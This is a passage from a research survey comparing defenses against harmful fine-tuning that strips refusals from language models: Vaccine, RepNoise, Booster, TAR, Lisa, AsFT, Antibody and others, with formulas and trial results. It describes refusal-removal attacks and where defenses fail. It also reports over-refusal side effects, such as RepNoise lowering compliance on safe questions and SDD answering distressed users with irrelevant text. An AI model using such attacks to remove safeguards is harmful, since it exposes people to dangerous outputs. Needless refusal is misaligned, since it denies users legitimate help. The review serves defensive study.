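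Guo and colleagues used the 1,000 examples mentioned in their title only for open-weight models. They trained the three commercial models on the full dataset of about 52,000 examples. They report no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning for the commercial models, so some of the damage may have come from the large amount of training. On the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, 88.5% of answers were safe after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.7% after the attack. The design of the data therefore mattered a great deal for that model, and probably for the commercial models too.

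All three commercial models were small, inexpensive versions. No published test from 2026 appears to cover harmful fine-tuning of a current flagship model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. One reason is limited access to fine-tuning. According to the Future of Life Institute, in November 2025 OpenAI customers could fine-tune only older or smaller models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, not the flagship GPT-5. Anthropic customers could fine-tune only the much older Claude 3 Haiku, not the flagship Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google did allow customers to fine-tune its flagship at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither FAR.AI nor Guo and colleagues tested it.

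The lack of tests is not evidence that newer models resist harmful fine-tuning. Limiting who can train a model protects it from outside customers, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if someone got that access.

Several of the models in these studies have also reached the end of their service. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, including customers' fine-tuned versions. Under OpenAI's current schedule, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions will follow on January 14, 2027. Anyone who removed the refusals from one of these hosted models will lose the altered copy, whereas an altered open-weight model can stay in use indefinitely.

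## Trials of defenses built into safety training

Alignment-stage defenses could help protect both hosted and open-weight models, whereas limiting who can fine-tune a hosted model does nothing for open weights. These defenses aim to make later harmful training either fail or produce a model that isn't useful. Hosted providers also like them because they require extra computing only once, during safety training, rather than for every customer's fine-tuning job.

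### The forerunner: self-destructing models

The idea is older than the first attacks on chat models. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed making a pretrained model so unhelpful for one chosen harmful task that an adversary would do just as well to start from scratch. They defined the adversary's advantage as

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_f M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_f M(f(\theta_r, D_n))$$

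Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\theta_r$ for random weights, $D_n$ for a dataset of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $f$ for a training procedure the adversary could try, and $M$ for performance on the task after that training. The defense works perfectly if the advantage is zero or less.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) uses two nested training loops. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that a copy trained this way would do worse on the harmful task, while preserving performance on a useful task.

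Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The useful task was to identify a person's profession, and the harmful task was to infer the person's gender, which stood in for a government sorting people by identity. Their simulated adversary could try 50 combinations of training settings. At every dataset size, the protected model learned to infer gender about as poorly as a model with random weights, and it still classified professions well. Simulating 16 training steps was enough to protect the model against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. A simpler method, designed to erase the information without simulating any training, gave no protection.

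This was a much easier problem than protecting a chat model. The developers knew exactly which task to block and had data for it, and the task had only two possible answers. Harmful requests to a chat model cover thousands of subjects, and the model already contains a lot of information about many of them.

### Fifteen defenses, four loss templates

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen defenses, including MLAC, and found that each has one of two goals. Twelve are anchoring defenses, which are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. The other three are self-destruction defenses, which let the model learn harmful behavior but are meant to ruin its general capability in the process.

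The fifteen also share four loss templates, meaning general forms of the quantity that safety training minimizes. All four start from

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = L_s(\theta) + L_c(\theta)$$

where $L_s$ is the loss on refusals of harmful requests and $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. A third quantity, $L_h$, is the loss on willing answers to harmful requests. An attacker trains the model to lower $L_h$.

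| Template | What the defense adds to safety training | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable refusals | Small disturbances that the refusals must survive | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| 2. Information removal | A term that scrambles activations on harmful text | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| 3. Simulated attack | A penalty computed after simulated harmful training | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
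| 4. Coupling | A link between learning harm and losing capability | SEAM, SDD |

The self-destruction defenses are CTRAP, SEAM and SDD. MLAC counts as anchoring despite its paper's title, because it keeps the harmful task hard to learn and leaves the rest of the model intact. The boundaries between templates are somewhat loose. For example, Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under template 1, but they describe it as training against generated harmful LoRA adapters, which fits template 3 at least as well.

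### Keeping refusals stable under disturbance

Template 1 asks for weights at which refusals survive the worst small disturbance:

$$\min_\theta \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta) \right]$$

The disturbance $\delta$ comes from an allowed set $\Delta$, usually all disturbances below a set size, and $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary performance counts. If $\delta$ is applied to the model's weights, training on this objective amounts to widening the safety basin, in its weakest direction, that Peng and colleagues described.

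Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, disturb the activations instead. They had noticed that when fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples, the model's activations on its original safety data moved further from where they had been. They guessed that this movement was what broke the refusals, so they trained the model to keep refusing while its activations moved:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta,\epsilon}(x_i), y_i\big)$$

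In this formula $x_i$ is one of $N$ harmful requests, $y_i$ is its safe answer, and $f_{\theta,\epsilon}$ is the model with a disturbance $\epsilon$ added to its activations. The total size of the disturbance across all layers can't exceed $\rho$. Each training step needs two passes through the model. The first finds how the loss depends on the activations $e_l$ at each layer $l$, which gives the most damaging disturbance,

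$$\epsilon_l = \rho \, \frac{\nabla_{e_l} L}{\|\nabla L\|}$$

where the gradient in the denominator covers all layers together. The second pass adds these disturbances and updates the weights to lower the loss anyway.

For the main test, Huang and colleagues safety-trained one copy of the pretrained Llama 2 7B in the ordinary way and another with Vaccine. They then fine-tuned both on 1,000 examples, mostly sentiment classification, with varying shares of harmful data. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model flagged.

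| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Average accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 94.4% to 93.4%. A training step took about twice as long (0.73 seconds instead of 0.37) but needed almost no extra memory.

Vaccine helped, but neither copy was safe. Almost half the answers from the ordinary copy were harmful even when the fine-tuning data was clean, so its safety training must have been far weaker than that of a commercial chat model. Vaccine's benefit also shrank from about 10 points when 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful to 3.4 points when 20% was. Li and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of defenses that train against disturbances. Huang and colleagues reply that a provider's screening would more easily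 catch a dataset with that much harmful material. This is reasonable for a hosted service, but people can fine-tune open weights without any screening.

Choosing the worst disturbance seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues used random noise instead, one setting gave 56.0% harmful answers and 73.8% accuracy on the task. Vaccine at a moderate strength gave 49.0% harmful answers and 93.6% accuracy.

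Later methods in this group mostly change where the disturbance is applied or how much memory it needs. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), or T-Vaccine, disturbs only selected layers, which saves enough memory for safety training to fit on a consumer graphics card. VAA disturbs the weights and focuses more on whichever group of safety examples the model is currently handling worse. LoX requires no further training. It finds the main directions in which safety training changed the weights and pushes the weights further along them.

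### Removing harmful information

A model can refuse reliably and still contain everything an attacker needs. Template 2 goes after that content:

$$\min_\theta \left[ L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta) \right]$$

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on harmful answers. $R_{\text{purge}}$ is large when the activations on harmful text still contain useful structure. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two added terms.

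*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise, the best-known method of this kind. Its purge term measures the distance, at each layer, between the model's activations on harmful answers and random Gaussian noise, so minimizing this distance makes those activations look like noise. Each training example pairs a harmful answer with a safe answer to the same question. RepNoise leaves out the tokens that both share, so the model can still understand the question well enough to refuse.

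Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama 2 7B Chat and then fine-tuned the model on harmful answers from BeaverTails. They ran six attacks, using 1,000 or 10,000 answers at each of three learning rates. They measured harmfulness as the average score from a classifier, between 0 and 1.

| Model | Before attack | Range after the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 |
| Extra ordinary safety training | 0.05 | 0.74–0.76 |
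| Vaccine (weaker setting) | 0.05 | 0.28–0.76 |
| Raising the harmful loss, without noise | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.13 |

The defense's side effects were mostly small. The model's MMLU score fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and the protected model learned five harmless tasks, such as turning a restaurant description into a structured record, as well as the original did. But it became more cautious. On safe questions that merely sound dangerous, full compliance fell from 88% to 71%, mainly because the model more often mixed an answer with a partial refusal.

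The training is fairly short, with a single pass over 10,000 pairs, but finding settings that work takes more work. Rosati and colleagues searched over learning rates, loss weights and numbers of passes, and had to search again for each new model. Doubling the defense's learning rate, or making a second pass over the data, left the model vulnerable to the strongest of the six attacks. An unlucky random seed raised harmfulness after that attack from about 0.1 to 0.75. A developer could test for an unlucky seed before release, but only against attacks it thought to try.

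It is less clear that RepNoise works by removing information. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers during the defense, the protection disappeared, which supports the view that RepNoise changes the model deeply. Raising the harmful loss without the noise term mostly altered the last layers, which may be why attackers undid it easily. But Rosati and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether an input was harmful, and its accuracy on the version of RepNoise in the main tests was only 0.003 lower than on the original model, a difference that could be chance. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a model could recognize harm without knowing how to do it, but the attack results are better established than the reason for them.

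### Simulating the attacker

MLAC's approach of training against a simulated attack carries over to chat models as template 3:

$$\min_\theta \left[ L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta') \right], \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the weights after simulated training on harmful data $D_h$, and the penalty $R$ is large when those weights have a property the developer doesn't want. The methods differ in how long the simulated attack lasts and in what $R$ measures.

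#### Booster: one simulated step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step. They minimize

$$L_s(\theta) + \lambda \left( L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|}\right) \right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the length of the simulated step and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The difference in the large brackets is how much the harmful loss drops in one step. Suppose, for illustration, that it drops from 3.0 to 2.6. The penalty is then $0.4\lambda$, and training tries to find weights where the drop is smaller. The penalty doesn't require the harmful loss itself to be high, only that an attacker's first step makes little progress.

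Computing the exact gradient of this penalty would require second derivatives, which are very expensive for a large model. Booster ignores them and updates the weights using

$$\nabla L_s(\theta) + \lambda \left( \nabla L_h(\theta) - \nabla L_h(\theta') \right)$$

This takes three passes through the model per training step, against one for ordinary safety training.

Huang and colleagues used 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers for the defense. They then fine-tuned the protected models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four ordinary tasks with harmful examples mixed in. They report average harmful scores up to 17.26% lower than with Vaccine and up to 20.08% lower than with RepNoise, with about the same accuracy on the customer's task.

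The design rests on an experiment with Llama 2 7B, in which training on harmful examples quickly lowered the harmful loss while training on sentiment data slightly raised it. Booster therefore targets openly harmful data. Its penalty has no obvious bearing on harmless data that weakens refusals in other ways, such as harmless requests that the model used to refuse. (Antibody adds to a similar penalty a second stage that acts during the customer's training run.)

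#### A hybrid of Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine acts on activations and Booster on weights, so a developer could use both. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) merged them into one training step. They computed the refusal gradient with Vaccine's disturbance in place and added Booster's difference of gradients, which took about four passes per step. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 500 harmful examples.

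| Defense | Refusals before attack | Refusals after | Moderation score after (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |

The hybrid refused least often, yet its answers had the lowest moderation score. Akram and colleagues suggest that disturbing activations makes the content milder, while Booster preserves the refusals themselves. The evidence is thin. They used ten test prompts and one run per method, and when they repeated the hybrid with identical settings, it refused 40% of the time instead of 20%. They also didn't attack an undefended model, so we can't tell how much any of the three defenses helped. Still, the results are a good reason to measure refusals and content separately, because the two measures can rank the defenses differently.

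#### TAR: a longer simulated attack

An attacker won't stop after one step. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate 64 steps of fine-tuning at a time. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}} \left[ L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}}) \right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

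$\mathcal{A}$ is a collection of attacks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from it. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$, measured on the data $D_{\text{TR}}$, is low if the safeguard still holds after the attack. $L_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless data $D_{\text{retain}}$ close to what they were. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the two losses.

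TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Draw an attack from the collection and run it on the current weights.
2. At points along the attack, measure the tamper-resistance loss and its gradient.
3. Return to the weights from before the attack and apply the gradients there, together with the gradient of the retain loss.

Applying gradients from the attacked weights to the original ones is an approximation, which avoids having to differentiate through the whole attack.

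Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when $L_{\text{TR}}$ rewarded high entropy than when it rewarded making the attacker's loss as high as possible. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, and rewarding it kept the attacker's loss high and flat throughout the simulated attack. When they rewarded high loss instead, the model learned to make the loss explode at the start of the attack, after which the simulated attacker quickly recovered.

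Most of their experiments concern dangerous knowledge rather than refusals. They tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct unable to answer expert multiple-choice questions on three subjects, where guessing scores 25%, and then attacked the model in up to 26 ways, usually with 500 training steps.

| Subject | Accuracy, no defense | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attack | Best earlier method, after attack |
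|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The protection extended to attacks much longer than the 64 steps that TAR had simulated. However, accuracy on the remaining subjects of MMLU fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR also required a lot of computation for a model that is small by current standards, using eight data-center GPUs and 48,000 steps of simulated attack (750 cycles of 64 steps).

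TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at blocking knowledge. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model also scored 6.3 rather than 8.1 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. TAR may work better for blocking knowledge because the defender has a clear target, which is to make the model's predictions on a subject nearly random. A model that refuses must still understand the request, and the attacker only has to change how it responds.

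TAR also allows some harmless customization. Fine-tuning the biosecurity-protected model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its biosecurity score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when the safeguard survived an attack, the model's general knowledge had usually collapsed along with its dangerous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this collapse as the attacker's problem, but acknowledge that it could also happen to an honest user whose data contained some of the blocked material.

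### Making harmful training damage the model

Self-destruction defenses produce that collapse on purpose. Template 4 does so without simulating an attack:

$$\min_\theta \left[ L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c) \right]$$

$D_h$ is harmful data, $D_c$ is data from ordinary tasks, and $L_{\text{couple}}$ is low when learning from $D_h$ makes the model worse at the tasks in $D_c$.

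SEAM uses the same kind of gradient conflict that can erode refusals during harmless fine-tuning. A small harmful training step changes the capability loss by about $-\eta \, g_h \cdot g_c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_h$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the harmful loss and the capability loss. SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes their product negative, so capability gets worse as the attacker makes progress. If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, a step of 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the capability loss by about 0.05. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss directly, so it has an anchoring component.

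This kind of trap depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient alone, because some direction lowers both losses unless the two gradients are exactly opposite. The angle between the gradients can also change as training moves away from the released weights.

SDD trains the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent, harmless answers to something else, so a question about making a weapon might get advice on growing tomatoes. An attacker has to undo this habit to make the model harmful, and SDD is intended to make that process also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. The training data is easy to produce, but a person who asks the released model something dangerous, perhaps in distress, gets an irrelevant reply, where an ordinary chat model would explain its refusal or suggest help.

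CTRAP pursues the goal of template 4 by the method of template 3. Like Booster, it simulates one harmful step during safety training:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_h(\theta)$$

Booster's penalty measures the attacker's progress, while CTRAP's penalty $R(\theta')$ is the loss on a fixed error token as the answer to ordinary conversation. Minimizing CTRAP's penalty makes the model answer everyday questions with the error token once it has taken the simulated attack step. The released model, which hasn't taken that step, should converse normally. Developers can therefore use the formula for a simulated attack either to keep the attacked model refusing or to make it stop working.

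Researchers can't tell from a harmfulness score alone whether a self-destruction defense worked, because the harmful loss is supposed to fall. They also have to measure capability throughout the attack and check what harmless fine-tuning does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data moved a model's weights in the same direction as harmful data, so customers who did nothing wrong might also trigger a defense that responds to movement in that direction. That risk matters more for a hosted provider, which can refuse or stop a suspicious job, than for the developer of an open-weight model, who has few other protections.

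### Who chooses the attack, the model and the data

In the trials of Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster and TAR, the people who designed the defense also chose the attacks. This is normal for a first test, and Tamirisa and colleagues went further than most by adding attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR. Still, defenses tend to do worse in other people's papers. Vaccine clearly beat ordinary safety training in its own tests, but against most of the attacks in the RepNoise paper, the model trained with it ended up about as harmful as the undefended one. RepNoise held harmfulness near 0.1 in its own tests, but in the TAR paper, attacks on a RepNoise model succeeded 74.5% of the time, slightly more often than on a model with ordinary refusal training. That comparison is rough because the RepNoise model was built on Llama 2 and the other on Llama 3. Later researchers had little incentive to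 tune a rival's method carefully, which probably explains part of why defenses do worse in later papers.

The attacks are also alike in that all of them train the model to imitate harmful answers, and none uses reinforcement learning. A defense can become too specific to the attacks used in its training. When Tamirisa and colleagues left one two-stage attack out of TAR's simulations, that attack restored biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After they added it, accuracy following the attack was 29.7%. This shows that a developer can patch a known weakness, but also that the original protection did not cover an attack left out of the simulations.

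Most of the models tested have about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learn more from harmful data, so they might be harder to protect. Protecting them would certainly take more computation, and Tamirisa and colleagues list scaling as an open problem for TAR. Rosati and colleagues did protect the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, after searching for settings again.

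The harmful data used to build a defense often closely resembles the data used to attack it. Booster's defense and attack sets contained different examples from the same collection. In the main RepNoise tests, the defense and attack used the same examples, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for the defender. They also found that RepNoise still worked when the attack used new examples, or whole categories of harm, that the defense hadn't seen, with harmfulness at or below 0.14. But these examples all came from BeaverTails. When the attack used 100 harmful questions and answers based on a different collection, harmfulness reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 for an attack of the same size with BeaverTails data. At the lowest learning rate, an attack that trained the model to continue toxic text did more damage to the model protected with BeaverTails data (0.63) than to the undefended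 one (0.40).

Further defensive training on 230 other examples from the new collection reduced harmfulness after that attack to 0.01. The defense could therefore handle the new data once the developer had some of it, but an attacker can use data that the developer never collected.

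## Trials of defenses that change the fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning-stage defenses change how a model learns from a customer's data by adding safety examples, penalizing certain changes to the model, or reducing the influence of suspicious examples. A hosted provider can use these defenses because it runs the training program. It also has the customer's actual data, while a developer who builds a defense into safety training has to guess what data an attacker will use.

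Defenses that change the fine-tuning run work only if whoever runs the training wants the model to keep refusing. That includes hosted services and careful developers who customize a model for their own product, but not someone who downloads the weights to remove the refusals. Even in a hosted service, the defense has to let the model learn the customer's task, and the provider has to pay to run it on every job.

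### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest approach is to add harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the customer's data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a few hundred safety examples, or 3% of the training data, made models like Meta's LLaMA much safer without a significant loss on standard ability tests. But the original LLaMA had no safety training to lose, so this shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, not that the refusals survive an attack. They also found that models trained on too many safety examples refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

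Mixing in a few safety examples helps less when the fine-tuning data is harmful. In their trials of AsFT, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples of which up to 20% were harmful. When 10% were harmful, a moderation model flagged 16.8% of answers to harmful requests if the run included safety examples and 17.6% if it didn't. When 20% were harmful, it flagged 21.2% with safety examples and 46.8% without. Adding safety examples did not reduce accuracy on the news task.

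Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between the two kinds of data. The provider trains for a number of steps on safety examples, then for a number of steps on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. Each phase also carries a penalty for moving far from where the previous phase ended:

$$L_{\text{phase}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{phase}}$ is the loss on that phase's data, $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ denotes the weights at the end of the previous phase, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

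The penalty is there because plain alternation worked poorly when the provider spent few steps on safety. Huang and colleagues varied how 1,000 steps were split, with 10% of the customer's data harmful:

| Safety steps / customer steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 / 1,000 | 51.6% |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4% |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0% |
| 900 / 100 | 37.3% |
| 1,000 / 0 | 34.0% |

They noticed that the weights moved further between phases when the split favored the customer's data, and guessed that this movement was erasing the effect of the safety phase. Adding the penalty lowered the harmful share by up to 6.5 percentage points more than alternation alone, and reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 points. They also proved, under some assumptions, that the alternation converges if $\rho$ is large enough. However, it converges to a compromise between two losses, and the proof doesn't establish how safe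 that compromise is. The last row of the table is also a reason for caution about the setting, because a model that never saw the customer's data still gave harmful answers a third of the time.

Lisa's results vary across later papers. In *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), it cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 5.9%, but in Yang and colleagues' AsFT trials with a 10% harmful share, it cut them only from 17.6% to 16.8%. The starting models may explain part of this difference. Nguyen and colleagues did the original safety training themselves with about 5,000 examples, so Lisa's safety phase could rehearse what the models had learned. Yang and colleagues started from Meta's chat model, whose safety training was far larger than anything Lisa could rehearse.

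### Protecting the start of an answer, and the rest of it

Much of the effect of harmful fine-tuning is on the first few words of an answer, so a provider can restrict changes there. The constrained loss of Qi and colleagues penalizes changes to the first five tokens, which made their own attack on Llama 2 less effective. The provider doesn't need safety examples or have to judge which of the customer's examples are harmful. However, the penalty could interfere with tasks such as classification, where the whole answer may be one or two words long.

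A model can also start to refuse and then comply. Tian and colleagues trained a Qwen coding model on harmful code examples and looked at 100 harmful requests for which the trained model still had a more than 60% chance of opening with a refusal. In 74 cases, the answer went on to include harmful content.

Their 2026 defense, SAFEHOLD, therefore protects a whole refusal. Before any job, the provider picks eight harmful requests, writes one standard refusal, and records the original model's predictions for the first token of its answer to each request. Every training step then minimizes

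$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) + \lambda_c L_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $q_i$ is the recorded prediction for request $i$, $p_i$ is the current one, and $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the ordinary training loss on every token of the standard refusal. The weights $\lambda$ and $\lambda_c$ balance the parts.

Tian and colleagues tested it on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 300 harmful examples and then asked the models for malicious code.

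| | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| No defense | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| Lisa | 47.4% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| SAFEHOLD | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

The defended models were safer than the originals, which had answered half the malicious requests before any attack. Supervising the whole refusal mattered a great deal. With only the first-token term, the attack success rate was 71.9%, and with only the refusal term it was 43.3%. (This isn't a test of the constrained loss, which protects five positions in all the customer's examples.)

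All the training examples were harmful, so the model had no legitimate task to learn, and the trial can't show how much SAFEHOLD would hinder an honest customer's fine-tuning. Undefended models answered 95% of malicious requests but refused 59% of harmless ones, which is strange, so the refusal column may also be measuring something other than refusals. The method is sensitive to $\lambda_c$. Halving it raised the average attack success rate from 23% to about 49%, and doubling it raised the rate to about 38%.

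### Keeping updates away from safety-related directions

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights that matter most for refusals doesn't stop an attack, because training can still remove refusals by changing the other weights. A less restrictive defense lets all the weights change but penalizes changes in directions that could weaken refusals.

AsFT applies this to the weights. Yang and colleagues subtract the weights of the model before safety training from its weights afterwards, and call the result the alignment direction. They then add a penalty to the customer's loss:

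$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \| C_\perp \Delta W \|^2$$

$\Delta W$ is the change fine-tuning has made to the weights, and $C_\perp$ keeps only the part of that change perpendicular to the alignment direction. The penalty is based on the paper's finding that the weights can safely move a long way along the alignment direction but not perpendicular to it.

| Harmful share of data | No defense | Safety examples mixed in | Lisa | AsFT |
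|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 21.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% |

In the news-classification trial, AsFT's protection depended on the source of the harmful examples. When they came from BeaverTails, 14.4% of answers were harmful with AsFT and 37.2% without a defense. Average accuracy on the task was 83.8% with AsFT and 83.3% without a defense.

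The explanation for AsFT's benefit is less certain than the benefit itself. Yang and colleagues show that harmful updates are almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, but so are random updates, as expected in a space with so many dimensions. Penalizing all movement perpendicular to one direction restrains nearly all movement, so part of AsFT's benefit may come from keeping the model close to where it started.

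RefusalGuard applies a similar penalty to the edits that ReFT makes to a model's activations. Asif and Amiri add

$$\lambda_{\text{geom}} \, \| P_{\text{ref}} (\tilde{h} - h) \|^2$$

to the loss, where $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ are the activations before and after the edit and $P_{\text{ref}}$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. The rest of the edit can change freely to serve the task.

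Trials with harmless data are the most useful to a provider. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on school mathematics, attack success rates on three tests were 34% to 39% with ordinary LoRA and 3.5% to 5.0% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the mathematics was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard. Results were similar for medical questions and general instructions, where RefusalGuard scored about two points lower on the task. The gap was larger after training on ten harmful examples, when the RefusalGuard model solved 67% of the mathematics problems and the LoRA model solved 76%.

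The comparison with LoRA favors the defense, since ReFT without the penalty also did less damage than LoRA. The safety figures also conflict, so the very low attack success rates are probably underestimates. Asif and Amiri count 99% of the protected Llama model's AdvBench answers after the harmful training as refusals, yet 21% of its answers got a top or near-top harm rating.

SWAT, which Du, Fan and colleagues introduced in *Toward Secure Tuning* (2026), changes the order of training. They measured how much each type of module in the model affects the internal features involved in safety, and picked out the types that affect them least. The provider trains mainly those modules in a warm-up phase, so that they take on more of the learning, and then trains the model in the normal way. Du and colleagues report much lower risk with no loss on the task, across several models and knowledge-heavy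 datasets. SWAT reduces the usual loss of task performance for the customer because nothing restrains the second phase. For the same reason, its protection presumably depends on the warm-up leaving little for the second phase to learn.

### Different instructions in training and in use

A hosted model usually receives a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user may not see. According to Nguyen and colleagues, PTST, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a general system prompt during fine-tuning and a safety prompt once the model is in use. The hope is that the model will tie what it learns from the customer's data to the general prompt and return to its original caution under the safety prompt. A similar effect occurred by accident in *Safety Offset Learning*, where a model that could use a superficial feature to identify which requests to answer hardly changed its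 behavior elsewhere.

This defense probably takes the least extra work of any in the section, because the training doesn't change. But the provider must control the instructions every time someone uses the model, and the skill the customer trained into the model has to carry over to a prompt that wasn't used in training.

A related method, BEA, adds safety examples containing a hidden trigger that later brings out refusals. This kind of conditioning can be unreliable. In trials by Yang and colleagues that varied the share of harmful data, BEA lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 21.5% to 14.8% and reduced accuracy by about four points. When they varied the source of the harmful data, BEA models averaged 20.8%, slightly worse than the 17.8% with no defense.

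### Making suspicious examples teach less

A provider that isn't sure which examples are harmful can keep them all and give the doubtful ones less weight. Antibody does this in two stages, the first of which prepares the model for the second.

During safety training, Nguyen and colleagues minimize

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_r L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta')$$

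$L_{\text{align}}$ is the usual loss on refusals. $L_{\text{sharp}}$ measures how far the loss on harmful answers could fall within one small step, so minimizing it weakens the gradients from harmful examples. This term is nearly the same as Booster's penalty, except that its strength $\lambda_t$ changes at each step and falls to zero when ordinary safety training is already making enough progress. The last term trains $\theta'$, a copy of the model that has taken a simulated harmful step, to keep giving generic refusals.

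During the customer's run, Antibody scores every example by comparing the answer in the data with a generic refusal $y_r$:

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y_r \mid x)}$$

A model that still refuses properly finds the refusal more likely for a harmful request, which gives a low score. Each group of $B$ examples that the program processes together, called a batch, then shares out its influence on the weights:

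$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights differ. For example, if $\tau = 1$ and a batch has three ordinary examples that score 2 and one harmful example that scores −3, the harmful one gets a weight of about 0.2%, instead of the 25% it would get in ordinary training. The program recalculates the scores at every step.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts one at a time on Llama 2 7B, with mathematics problems as the task and 20% harmful data:

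| Defense | Harmful answers | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flatter harmful loss | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| With weighted examples added | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| With the simulated-step term added (full Antibody) | 1.2% | 15.1% |

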